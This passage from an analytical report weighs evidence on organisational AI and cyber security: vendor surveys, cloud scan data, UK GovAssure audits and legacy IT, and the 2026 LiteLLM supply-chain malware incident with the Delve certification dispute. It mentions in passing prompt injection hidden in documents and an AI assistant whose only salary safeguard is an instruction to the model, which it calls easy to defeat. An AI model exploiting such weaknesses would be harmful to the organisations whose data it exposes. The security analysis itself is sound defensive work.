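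| Sprinto | Number not published in the news report | Nearly 70% track AI rules and prepare to comply | 21% have controls against leaks of confidential data to outside AI tools |
| CYE | Number not published in the summary | "Govern" is the highest-scoring function of NIST's AI RMF | "Manage" is the lowest, at 2.22 |
| Pentera | 300 US security chiefs and senior security leaders | No figure | 75% rely on existing controls and 11% have tools made for AI |

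All of these accounts paraphrase the questions, and none describes a random sample. DSIT says its own results cannot be compared with government surveys from 2012 to 2015, partly because the earlier ones used a self-selecting online sample weighted towards large businesses. People who volunteer for a security company's poll may care more about security than their peers, or may have just had a bad year for security incidents, so it is hard to say whether such polls make companies look better or worse than they are. A poll of professionals can also count an employer twice if two respondents work there.

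CYE's result is the only one in the table tied to a particular framework, and one of the hardest to interpret, because the summary gives neither the scale for the 2.22 score nor the scores of the other functions. The gap between "govern" and "manage" could therefore be large or trivial. CYE also found the largest yearly improvement in Switzerland, after new rules on cyber reporting and resilience took effect, and suggests that enforceable deadlines speed up progress. That may well be true, but a company can also raise its score by preparing better documents for the regulator.

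A sponsor's interest has more influence on which questions pollsters ask and how they describe the results than on whether the answers are true. Pentera's director contrasts tools made for AI with "legacy security controls", a category that includes security tools for the cloud and for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another and on which AI systems depend. Emerging Europe reports that the two most common types of AI incident in IBM's study were cloud misconfigurations and compromised connected applications, APIs or plug-ins, at 27% each. Existing cloud and API security tools are meant for these problems. NIST also treats ordinary controls as relevant to AI, since it builds its AI overlays on top of them. The 75% who rely on existing tools may therefore be covering some of the most frequent weaknesses, though such tools offer much less protection against a prompt injection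 hidden in a document.

Half of the respondents in The Hacker News article named a lack of internal expertise as a main obstacle to securing AI, 48% named limited visibility of how their organisation uses it, and 36% named a shortage of suitable tools. Only 17% named budget. If these answers are accurate, buying AI security products would not solve the main problem at many firms, because they would still lack people who can set the products up and judge the results. The findings also suit Pentera, a testing firm that benefits when customers have money to spend and feel they need outside help.

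ISACA's best-known result is that 56% of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident. This measures what respondents knew, and an auditor may not know how to stop an AI office assistant that an engineer at the same company could stop in a minute. The 12% with a regularly tested shutdown process is a more useful figure, because a company that tests the process has some evidence that it works. Of the figures in the table, it comes closest to measuring operating effectiveness.

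The polls also use "incident" in different senses. TechInformed reports that 54% of organisations in the Check Point survey had confirmed an AI-related security incident. The incidents included staff using unapproved AI (41%) and attackers using AI-generated content in phishing or deepfakes (37%). A company with no AI systems can still receive AI-written phishing emails. More than 30% of the organisations in the Sprinto report had faced a "major" AI-related incident, and a Cloud Security Alliance study paid for by the security firm Zenity found that 47% had had an incident involving an AI agent. None of these figures can be used as a breach rate for judging a framework.

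### Policy totals and control totals

Wherever the table has both kinds of figure, the one for policy is higher than the one for practice. Part of this gap comes from how the questions are built, though commentators usually read it as proof that companies write policies and ignore them. An organisation can only enforce and audit a policy it has, so Check Point's figure for doing so (14%) could never be higher than its figure for having a policy (45%). If all of the 14% are among the 45%, about three in ten organisations with a policy enforce and audit it. The ISACA and Sprinto results compare a broad activity with one specific, demanding control, which will nearly always be rarer.

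For other pairs of questions, more organisations report having controls than having a policy or adhering to a scheme. In IBM's 2026 study, 40% had access controls on AI and 32% had a finished AI policy. Among the businesses DSIT surveyed, those with the five Cyber Essentials controls outnumber those adhering to the scheme by almost five to one.

Judging frameworks requires knowing whether organisations with a policy are more likely to have the controls, and separate totals for each cannot show this. Of the 602 organisations in IBM's study, about 193 had an AI policy and 241 had access controls on AI. These totals would fit if all 193 organisations with a policy had the controls, along with only 48 of the other 409 (12%), which would suggest that policies lead to controls. They would also fit if none of the 193 had the controls and 241 of the others did (59%), which would suggest that companies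 write policies instead of installing controls.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Ponemon could narrow it down by publishing a table that combines both answers, if it recorded them for each organisation. The table would also need a breakdown by size, because large companies tend to have more policies and more technical controls. In DSIT's survey, 89% of large businesses have a formal cyber security policy and 90% require two-factor authentication, compared with 36% and 47% of businesses overall. Without the breakdown, readers could attribute to the policy an effect that comes from having a larger IT department.

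None of these surveys publishes figures comparing the share of a framework's adopters that have a given AI control with the share of similar non-adopters that have it. Such a comparison would also need to define "adopted", because respondents could truthfully report adoption on the basis of a board resolution, a slide in a presentation or a completed mapping of every system to every requirement.

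### A scan of AI software in the cloud

Survey respondents can only report on the AI systems they know about, so when they say they control access to AI, their answer does not cover tools they have not found. Among the security leaders in Pentera's survey, 67% had limited visibility of how their organisation used AI, and none claimed full visibility. In the Check Point survey, 44% of organisations could not trace where sensitive data went once it entered an AI workflow.

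Automated scans avoid this problem for the systems they cover. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) summarises data collected from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 by Orca Security, which sells a cloud security platform. In that data, 99.9% of AI vulnerability alerts with an available fix remained unpatched.

The figure depends on what counts as an alert. AI systems rely on packages, ready-made software that engineers install, for example to run a model or connect it to a database. When somebody discovers a security flaw in a package, the flaw usually goes into a public database with a severity score, CVSS, from 0 to 10. A scanner typically compares the packages on each machine with such a database and raises an alert for every match, so one outdated package on 500 machines can produce 500 alerts. Woo's article does not define Orca's alerts, but they probably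 work in much the same way.

The 99.9% is thus a share of alerts, and the share of firms at risk could be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 companies each had one alert and fixed it, while a hundredth company had 98,901 alerts and fixed none. Then 99.9% of the 99,000 alerts would be unpatched, even though 99 of the 100 companies had fixed all of theirs.

The counting method can also push the figure towards 100%. Many scanners close an alert once engineers have installed the fix. If Orca counted the alerts open on a given day, nearly all would be unpatched by definition, even at a company that fixes every flaw within a week. Judging how well companies patch would require knowing how many alerts they closed over a period and how quickly.

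Woo's other figures are easier to use because they are percentages of organisations. Of those running AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability. A large company with thousands of machines could easily have one, and a flaw in a package that no attacker can reach may do no harm. Of organisations using AI, 29.5% had at least one AI credential stored in an insecure place. This is more worrying, since a thief who finds such a key can use it straight away. Among organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, 80% had left five insecure default settings in place at once, including administrator rights and direct exposure to the internet. It is unclear whether a single forgotten test machine was enough to put an organisation in this group.

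Another result is that between 87% and 98% of AI workloads lack customer-managed encryption, which uses keys that the customer controls. The large cloud providers usually still encrypt the stored data with their own keys. A company has reason to manage the keys itself if it needs to keep the provider from accessing its data or must follow strict rules on where the data may go. The provider's encryption may be adequate for many others.

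Orca's customers are also not a random sample. They run systems in the cloud and have bought a scanner, so they may be more careful or more exposed than the average company. Orca, like the sponsors of the polls, sells a remedy for what it found. But scan data have a clear advantage over survey answers because they don't depend on what people at the companies remember or how they choose to present it.

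These two kinds of evidence are still hard to compare. DSIT found that 73% of large businesses had a policy to install security updates within 14 days, while Orca's 99.9% counts alerts, mostly at other companies, so the figures don't contradict each other. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to record, for each company, whether it had such a policy and what share of its fixable flaws were still open 14 days after the fix came out. If companies with a policy did no better than those without, the policy would be only a compliance document.

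Even a very good package scan covers only part of AI security. It would not detect unapproved chatbots or an office assistant that draws on a payroll folder open to all staff.

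## Government audits: self-assessment, old IT and unfilled posts

None of the surveys in the previous section had an outsider check what organisations reported about themselves. The UK government has run such checks on some of its own systems and found that departments had rated themselves too highly. The published results concern government IT in general, but they matter for AI as well. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, told MPs in March 2025 that anyone who deploys AI on top of insecure technology has to manage the weaknesses underneath (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

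### From self-assessment to outside review

In 2018 the Cabinet Office set minimum cyber security standards and asked departments to report every year whether they met them. No independent reviewer checked the answers, according to *Government cyber resilience* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. The Cabinet Office used these reports to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022.

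In April 2023 the UK government introduced a new scheme, GovAssure, which uses the Cyber Assessment Framework. This framework describes the results an organisation should achieve and was written by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security. Each department chooses some of its critical systems and agrees with the Cabinet Office whether they must meet a "baseline" or an "enhanced" set of outcomes. The department then assesses itself and gathers evidence. An independent reviewer examines the self-assessment and the evidence and writes a report, and the department agrees an improvement plan with the Cabinet Office.

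In the first round, which ended in July 2024, 35 organisations assessed 72 systems and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found significant gaps in several fundamental controls across departments, including asset management (knowing which systems and data a department has), protective monitoring (watching them for signs of attack) and response planning. The Cabinet Office told ministers that the cyber risk to government was extremely high.

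| Subject | What departments reported | What an outside check found |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the security standard | About 25% met the minimum standards in 2022 | A "substantially lower" share met the tougher GovAssure outcomes |
| Resilience of critical systems | Their own assessments of 72 systems | Worse results for the 58 reviewed, with the widest gaps in the least mature organisations |
| Old systems still in use | At least 228 in March 2024 and 319 in January 2025 | No independent check |

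Some of the drop in the first row comes from a stricter standard. Bella Powell, the Cabinet Office's cyber director, told the Public Accounts Committee that the old standard had demanded much less. The second row is better evidence because departments and reviewers judged the same systems against the same outcomes. The National Audit Office reports that departments "largely overestimated" their resilience, but it does not say by how much.

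Powell also said that organisations with higher independent scores were better at assessing themselves. Some of this pattern could be an artefact, because a strict reviewer both lowers an organisation's score and widens the gap between that score and its self-assessment, and an organisation with a high score has less room to overrate itself. But neither effect explains why departments as a whole rated themselves too highly, unless reviewers were generally too strict.

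If weak organisations exaggerate more than strong ones, surveys make organisations look more alike than they are. For example, if a strong department deserves 80 points out of 100 and gives itself 85, while a weak one deserves 40 and gives itself 65, the real difference is 40 points but the reported difference is 20. A survey comparing adopters of a framework with other organisations could therefore understate the benefit of adoption. It could also overstate the benefit if adoption mainly teaches staff which answers an assessor wants.

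GovAssure is an audit based on evidence that departments supply, so a clean review does not mean that somebody tried to break in and failed. Most organisations assessed only one to three systems. The Cabinet Office has not tried to count all critical systems, but it believes that the 72 are a small proportion of them. Powell said that the choice was meant to be representative, and that outcomes such as asset management concern the whole organisation anyway. But departments helped choose the systems, and it would be natural for them to put forward those with good records.

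### Old systems outside the audit

GovAssure's biggest omission was legacy IT, meaning old systems that are hard to patch, monitor or connect to modern access controls. The Cabinet Office left it out because many of the recommended controls would not apply to it. The Cabinet Office's definition of a "critical" system also excludes legacy systems, so an old database could be essential to a public service and still not count as critical. Clive Betts, the committee's deputy chair, objected at the hearing that the government was still relying on self-assessment for its worst systems.

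The government learns about these systems from a separate risk questionnaire that departments answer themselves. In March 2024 they reported at least 228 legacy systems, according to the National Audit Office, and 63 (28%) had a red rating, meaning that operational or security failures were likely and would do serious damage. By January 2025 the total was 319, with almost a quarter rated red. Officials were extending the exercise, which brought more existing systems to light, so the number of old systems probably did not grow by 91. In a wider review of public bodies, about 15% could not say what legacy IT they had.

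Joanna Davinson, then the government's interim chief digital officer, told the Public Accounts Committee that many old systems are isolated from other networks and sit in suppliers' data centres, and that most are not rated red. This may be true, and isolation is a sensible protection, but the National Audit Office had already pointed out that the government had no detailed assessment of how well departments isolate their old systems.

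The British Library attack of October 2023 shows what can happen when old systems are not well separated. A criminal group called Rhysida used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The Library refused to pay, and the group released about 600 gigabytes of stolen data. According to the National Audit Office, the Library concluded that old technology had made the attack worse in three ways. The design of its old network let the attackers reach more systems than a modern one would have. Its older applications substantially increased the amount of customer and staff data on the network. Recovery took longer because staff had to modify or rebuild some systems that would not run on modern servers or with modern security controls.

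All of these concern how much damage the attackers did and reveal little about how they got in. By March 2024 the Library had counted £600,000 in directly attributable costs. A year later Powell put the total at £6 million to £7 million, over 40% of the Library's financial reserves.

### An AI assistant on an old server

The office assistant from the first section shows why a control can fail on old equipment. In its safer design, the search component uses the permissions of the employee who asks the question. Suppose the payroll files are on a server that predates the company's individual user accounts and accepts only one login, which several programs share.

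When a sales representative asks about a colleague's pay, the search component has to log in with the shared account. The server receives the same name and password as it would for a payroll clerk, so it cannot distinguish the two requests. Even if the company writes the access rule into its policy and configures everything else correctly, the server cannot enforce the rule.

Logging fails for the same reason. The server can record that the shared account opened the salary file at 10:14, but not on whose behalf. The assistant may keep a record of who asked what, and an investigator could match the two by time. This works only if every request goes through the assistant. If somebody takes the shared password and opens the file directly, the server's log entry looks no different.

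The third problem is that the manufacturer usually stops publishing security updates once it stops supporting the server, so known flaws stay open. Some common measures don't capture this. Many companies have a policy of installing updates within 14 days of release, and a company with an unsupported server still complies because there are no updates to install. The server would also be missing from a figure like Orca's 99.9%, which counts only flaws with an available fix.

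The company has four realistic options. It can move the files to a modern system, which is the best solution but requires deciding who may read each file, perhaps for the first time in years. It can keep the server out of the assistant's index and accept a less useful assistant. It can put a separate program, called a gateway, in front of the server to check each employee's identity against a list before fetching a file. Or it can let the search component read everything and tell the model not to reveal salaries, which is the cheapest way to keep the files available and the easiest to defeat.

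### How a missing control can count as met

An assessment form usually has a box for each requirement, and a company with this server can often fill in the access box without fixing the server.

When a server cannot meet a security requirement, a manager can sign an exception, which states that the server cannot comply and that the company accepts the risk until a set date. This can be good practice because it forces somebody to examine the problem and take responsibility for it. It becomes a formality when the manager renews the exception every year and the summary for the board counts approved exceptions as compliance.

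Another way is a compensating control, a substitute safeguard used where the required one cannot be installed. The gateway is an example, and it can work well if the company also changes the shared password, keeps it from staff, and blocks every other route to the server. An assessor who sees the gateway in a diagram and doesn't ask about those steps may accept a safeguard that anyone with the old password can bypass. The GovAssure framework is based on outcomes, so a department could reasonably argue that a substitute satisfies it. The earlier standard prescribed more of the controls, which would have made this harder to argue but also left less room for a good substitute.

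The last way is to narrow the scope. If four of a company's 40 systems fail, 90% comply. If the company declares those four to be legacy and leaves them out, its score rises to 100%, even though it has changed nothing on any server and the four may hold its most sensitive data. The Cabinet Office had a practical reason for leaving legacy IT out of GovAssure, and it said openly that it had done so. But the effect on the results is similar, because the weaknesses that reviewers found come from the newer part of the government's IT. The National Audit Office expects the legacy systems to be less resilient.

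These shortcuts aren't necessarily dishonest, but a single percentage hides them. An assessor can keep them visible by reporting four numbers (controls met directly, controls met by a substitute, exceptions, and systems out of scope) and stating what data the systems in the last three groups hold.

### What lapses when a post is empty

An AI access control also needs people after its installation. For the assistant, someone has to do the following work, which recurs for as long as the company uses it:

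| Task | When it falls due | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Change access when staff join, move or leave | Each time | A clerk who has left the payroll team still gets salaries from the assistant |
| Review who can open each indexed folder | Every few months | A folder opened up for one project stays open to all staff |
| Approve new data sources | When a team asks | Teams connect folders that nobody has checked |
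| Replace the search component's credentials | On a schedule, and after any leak | A stolen key keeps working |
| Read the logs and follow up odd requests | At least weekly | The incident register stays empty while data leaks |
| Re-examine exceptions and substitutes | When each one expires | A temporary gap becomes permanent |
| Repeat the leak tests | After a model update or reorganisation | The last good result describes a system that has since changed |

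Each task is small, but if together they take three hours a week per system, a department with twenty similar systems needs sixty hours a week, or more than one and a half full-time posts, for access control alone. Automation helps with some of the tasks. A link to the personnel system can remove a leaver's access the same day, but somebody has to notice when the link breaks, and it can't cover the old server with its shared account. The gateway in front of that server adds another list to maintain, so old IT and staff shortages make each other worse.

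Most of these lapses also go unnoticed at first. On the day the security engineer leaves, the settings are still in place, and a configuration export would pass an audit. The control then becomes less effective with every reorganisation and every departed employee whose access nobody removes. To detect this, an auditor would have to look for dated evidence that staff have done the work, such as completed access reviews.

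In 2023–24, one in three of central government's cyber security posts was vacant or filled by a temporary worker, according to the National Audit Office. Several departments' cyber teams had vacancy rates above 50%, which kept core assurance functions from running effectively. Temporary staff made up 70% of the specialist security architects in post, who design how systems fit together securely. Temporary staff cost at least twice as much as permanent civil servants.

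The one-in-three figure is a poor measure of undone work because it counts posts filled by contractors as well as empty ones. Betts asked at the hearing how many posts had nobody in them, and the officials could not say. He also cited 751 current cyber vacancies, and the witnesses did not dispute the number, but in the National Audit Office's report it is the Cabinet Office's forecast of vacancies in 2030. The Cabinet Office thought its training and recruitment schemes could fill 399 of those if fully funded. Still, relying on contractors creates a risk for exceptions and compensating controls. If the architect who designed the gateway leaves and nobody wrote down which routes to the server have to stay blocked, a successor can reopen one by accident.

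Audits also take up security staff's time. Powell told the Public Accounts Committee that GovAssure requires a lot of evidence from departmental teams, and that teams who spent all their time on it would be less able to install patches or design updates. Departments delivered their first assessments up to four months late, citing cyber incidents and staff shortages. This partly supports critics of frameworks, though the old self-assessments, which presumably took less work, gave the government a misleading picture. Because of the workload, officials do not plan to assess every system. By March 2025 departments had submitted about 100 assessments for the second round.

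### Whether priorities are the real bottleneck

Old servers and unfilled posts are convenient explanations for managers because both seem to be somebody else's fault. A competing explanation is that departments could have done much more with what they had, but their leaders had other priorities and nobody was clearly responsible for the risk.

GovAssure excluded legacy systems, which allows a rough test of whether old IT is the main reason for departments' security weaknesses. It cannot be the main reason in the systems reviewed. Response planning is the clearest case. A department can write and rehearse a plan for a cyber attack without replacing any servers. Powell called response planning "low-hanging fruit" and relatively easy to improve, but departments were weak at it. According to the National Audit Office, the NCSC offers to help departments rehearse their plans, but few accept.

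The government allocated £1.3 billion to departments for cyber security and legacy IT in the 2021 Spending Review, but from January 2023 some of them cut their security programmes substantially to pay for other priorities. Departments' most senior boards often had no member with digital or cyber expertise. Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told MPs that the government had probably not given cyber security enough priority. UKAuthority's *MPs highlight gaps in Whitehall's cyber resilience* reports that the committee reached a similar view in May 2025, finding that departments had underestimated the threat and so their funding decisions did not reflect its urgency.

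But old IT can hold back newer systems indirectly. Keeping legacy systems running took nearly half of the government's £4.7 billion IT spending in 2019, money that could have paid for monitoring or staff. It is also hard to keep a good inventory when some systems are modern and others are forty years old and run by suppliers. Half of departments told the Cabinet Office in 2022 that legacy IT was a critical risk to meeting their security targets. Departments put the worst systems first. By March 2024 they had fully funded plans to fix 49 of the 63 red-rated systems, compared with 59 of the other 165, but more than half of the total still had no fully funded plan.

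The evidence for blaming skills shortages is somewhat weaker than the headlines suggest. In its press release, *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*, the National Audit Office calls skills gaps "the biggest risk" to building resilience. In the report itself, the claim comes from departments' cyber leaders, who call the gaps "one of the biggest" risks to meeting their targets. The US security chiefs in Pentera's survey also blamed a lack of expertise more often than budget. Security leaders see the shortage every day, but they also gain from more posts and higher pay.

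Some of the shortage was the government's own doing. Hiring some technology specialists took up to nine months, according to Little, and a pilot in her department cut this to two weeks. Caps on headcount and recruitment freezes kept some departments from using the central training schemes. When the Cabinet Office set up its cyber directorate in November 2022, 32% of the posts were vacant. This fell to about 12% by May 2024, and Little told MPs in March 2025 that the team was at full strength. This shows that effort can reduce vacancies even when private firms pay more. Every department could not necessarily do the same, because a central cyber team is an attractive employer and Little said that small policy departments struggle to recruit such people.

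Priorities and ownership therefore look like the earlier cause, because leaders decide whether to replace a server or speed up hiring. But even after leaders made security a priority, the old server and the vacancies would limit which controls worked for a year or more. Response planning and access reviews could improve fairly quickly, but enforcing access rules on payroll files behind a shared account would take longer unless the company kept those files out of the assistant.

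### Changes since the first round

The first round ended with improvement plans, which the Cabinet Office had agreed with departments by August 2024. By November it had not asked for progress reports, and departments could not yet say whether they would get the money for the plans. In January 2025 the government still lacked a full set of measures of whether its security work was effective, apart from the GovAssure results.

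MPs praised GovAssure in their May 2025 report but criticised the gaps around it. Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn* reports that they found "multiple fundamental control failures" in departments and noted that the government's knowledge of legacy IT still came from self-assessment. Computer Weekly's *Government will miss cyber resiliency targets, MPs warn* (2025) reports that they also expected the Cabinet Office to miss its targets for the end of 2025.

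In January 2026, the UK government's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) went further, stating that the target of making all public bodies resilient to known attacks by 2030 was "not achievable". It attributes the problem both to accountability structures that "have failed" to produce the right level of resilience and to legacy systems that modern security measures often cannot defend. The plan makes each organisation's accounting officer, the senior official who answers for its spending, personally accountable for cyber risk. That official must ensure that controls are "implemented and effective", which covers two of the stages between adoption and outcome. A new Government Cyber Unit, with more than £210 million of central investment, is to expand a team of technical experts who go into organisations and fix specific weaknesses. A new Government Cyber Profession is meant to improve recruitment,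 training and pay.

The plan also treats risks from the widespread use of new technology, such as generative AI, as government-wide and assigns them to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Each organisation is responsible for its own misconfigurations. If several departments used the same AI assistant, DSIT would be responsible for a flaw in the product, while each department would be responsible for any payroll folder it left open. Responsibility for a shared login on an old server could be unclear, because the department owns the server but the assistant's design makes the login dangerous.

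Personal accountability should make senior officials pay more attention, but it also gives them a stronger reason to want good ratings. An accounting officer who has to explain every red rating to a central committee may be quicker to approve an exception or classify an awkward system as legacy. The plan has the Government Cyber Unit check departments against its requirements, but this will help only if the unit also examines what departments have left out.

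*Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, quotes an analyst named MacColl. He saw more urgency in government but was sceptical that its measures and funding could make a difference.

Ministers told the UK Parliament that month that GovAssure was entering its third year, but the plan's introduction still uses first-year results to describe the weaknesses. Those results do not show whether the departments that did badly in 2024 have improved. Repeat results for the same systems would show this if reviewers applied the same standard each time. Little told MPs that the government intends to keep raising the standard as threats change, which makes sense for security but means that a department could improve and still get a lower score.

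Linking the results to actual breaches would be harder still. The National Audit Office found no public data on the number and severity of cyber attacks on central government. The nearest figure is the number of breaches central government reported to the Information Commissioner's Office, which was up to 114 between July 2023 and June 2024, compared with 65 the year before. GovAssure's first round was under way for most of that time. The rise does not show that the scheme failed, because better monitoring finds more breaches and the regulator's figures can count a breach more than once if it affected several types of data. Some departments were reluctant to tell the rest of government about their incidents, so even the officials who run GovAssure may not know whether the departments with the best reviews have fewer breaches.

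## Case reports from AI suppliers: certificates, controls and breaches

The UK government sent independent reviewers into its departments, but private buyers can rarely do the same with a supplier. A company buying an AI office assistant usually asks for the supplier's security certificate or audit report, and often has little else to go on. When attackers get into a certified supplier, the investigation can show which controls were missing despite the certificate. One of the best-documented cases is LiteLLM, an AI gateway. In March 2026, while it was advertising two well-known security credentials, attackers put credential-stealing malware into two of its releases.

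### How the malware got into LiteLLM

An AI gateway is a program that connects a company's own software to AI models from different suppliers. The gateway LiteLLM gives developers a single interface to more than 100 models and tracks what they spend, according to TechInformed. Many developers install it from PyPI, the public repository of Python software. LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

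The attack started in Trivy, an open-source tool maintained by Aqua Security that scans software for known security flaws. On March 19, attackers used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe the malicious scanner had access to LiteLLM's publishing credentials during a scan, which let the attackers obtain them.

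On March 24 the attackers uploaded two versions to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 about 15 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys engineers use to log in to servers. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines with access to Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, it also tried to read every stored secret and install a backdoor on each computer in the group.

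The discovery came from outside LiteLLM and involved some luck. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how a plugin for a code editor installed the new version on an engineer's machine as one of its components. The new version contained a file that ran whenever Python started. That file launched another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and the copies multiplied until the machine crashed. The crash came from a bug in the malware, and without it the engineer might have noticed nothing. FutureSearch traced the cause and reported it to PyPI.

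LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI says it was 2 hours and 32 minutes, with the first malware report arriving after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI ran the quarantine, and because LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended before that first report. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice to users than in its estimate, asking anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems.

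Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Based on the normal rate of installs, PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installs were "unpinned", meaning the user's system fetched the latest version instead of a fixed one. Probably far fewer organisations were affected, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 vouch for

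LiteLLM had a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant follows rules set by the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, and reports on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO 27001 is the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, and its certificate likewise covers the management process.

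A Type 2 report is therefore one of the few documents a buyer can request that should show whether a supplier's controls work in practice. An older copy of LiteLLM's documentation listed its Type 2 report as in progress and due by April 15, 2025. By the time of the attack, the company's enterprise page listed certifications for both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* noted that the website still displayed these credentials on March 25, the day after the attack.

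But the SOC 2 criteria are general, and the company writes the description of its system and controls that the auditor tests. The criterion most relevant to this attack is CC 9.2, on vendor management. TechInformed cites AICPA guidance that auditors can use CC 9.2 to report vendor management that doesn't work properly. A company could plausibly meet the criterion with a list of vendors and a yearly review of each, without anyone checking which version of a scanner the release pipeline downloads.

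The audit report may also leave out the part of the business that attackers use. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises buyers to ask which systems are in scope, when the testing took place and what has changed since. These questions matter for LiteLLM because the malware reached users only through its PyPI packages. Its hosted service and official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) were unaffected. If LiteLLM's audit covered only the hosted service, even a careful auditor would have had no reason to examine how the company published packages. LiteLLM offered its reports on request to customers on its enterprise plan, so most users of the free package could not easily find out what the audit covered.

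### Controls that would have stopped the attack

Dholakia and Jaff name three weaknesses in the pipeline. Each has a well-understood remedy, and an auditor could have looked for it:

| Weakness | Remedy | What would have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline fetched Trivy without fixing the version | Accept only an exact, verified copy | The malicious scanner would not have run | Read the pipeline's configuration |
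| Scanning and publishing shared one environment | Run them separately | The scanner would have found no publishing credentials | Try to read the credentials from the scanning step |
| Long-lived publishing credentials sat in the environment | Issue short-lived ones for each release | Stolen credentials would probably have expired before use | List stored credentials and their age |

Locking software to one version is the most direct defense against a poisoned dependency, meaning outside software that has become malicious. But a pipeline that selected a version by its label could still have received a malicious file, because the attackers also took over Trivy's version labels. PyPI recommends identifying software by a cryptographic fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the contents.

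Separating scanning from publishing would have been safer, since it works even when a company has pinned a version that later turns out to be malicious. It also follows the principle of least privilege, because a scanner has to read LiteLLM's code but doesn't need to publish anything.

An audit could hardly have caught the malicious upload, which happened once and lasted a few hours. But an auditor who read the pipeline's configuration on an ordinary day could have seen the weaknesses that allowed it. Whether the auditor would have looked depends on how LiteLLM described its controls. If the control was "we scan our software for vulnerabilities", the company could truthfully have shown that the scanner ran, even though the attackers got in through the scanner.

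Long-lived credentials that any step in a pipeline can read are a risk whichever step goes wrong, even if it would be harsh to expect an auditor to foresee an attack through Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Datadog Security Labs describe a campaign that had already moved through several other targets, including the security company Checkmarx, before it reached PyPI. PyPI supports short-lived publishing credentials, which LiteLLM adopted after the attack.

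Users could protect themselves too. Those who had fixed LiteLLM to an older version and did not update it on March 24 were safe. So were those with a three-day waiting period for new releases, because PyPI blocked the malware within three hours. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to let urgent ones through. Systems that always installed the latest version were the most exposed that day, although this practice looks diligent on a patching report.

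### Mercor and the limits of what victims disclose

The best-known victim is Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company, whose customers also include Anthropic, confirmed a major data breach. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it. The acknowledgement came about a week after the malicious releases.

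Meta paused its projects with Mercor after the breach, according to a WIRED report relayed by TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reports that some contractors on those projects could not log hours. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor but was investigating whether the breach had exposed any of its training data. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected and had brought in outside forensics experts.

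What the attackers took is much less certain. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the claim, and a group trying to sell data has reason to exaggerate. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats the exposure of sensitive customer data as established, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no evidence of its own. Anyone who counts breaches from such databases should check the victim's statement.

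Mercor supplied OpenAI and Meta, and its software used LiteLLM, a free package. Even if OpenAI and Meta had checked Mercor's certificates thoroughly, they would have learned little about LiteLLM and even less about the scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check it.

### The dispute over Delve

Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM obtained both certifications through Delve, a start-up that sells software for getting through security audits. Delve told Inc. (2026) in January that it had over 1,000 customers. An anonymous author accused Delve of fraud five days before the malware appeared.

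*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), whose author writes as an employee of a company that used Delve, alleges that the service gave customers ready-made evidence of board meetings, security exercises and risk assessments that had never taken place. The article says customers could either accept this evidence with a click or do most of the work by hand. It also says that Delve published a page listing the company's security measures before the company had done any work, and that more than half of those measures were never put in place.

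DeepDelver's more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and that audit firms signed them without checking independently. The allegation is based on a leaked spreadsheet with links to draft reports. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly used nearly identical text. This is the 99.8% cited in Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026), according to which the reports differed only in the customer's name, logo and signature. The percentage is the share of reports with matching text, so it doesn't mean that 99.8% of the controls were fake.

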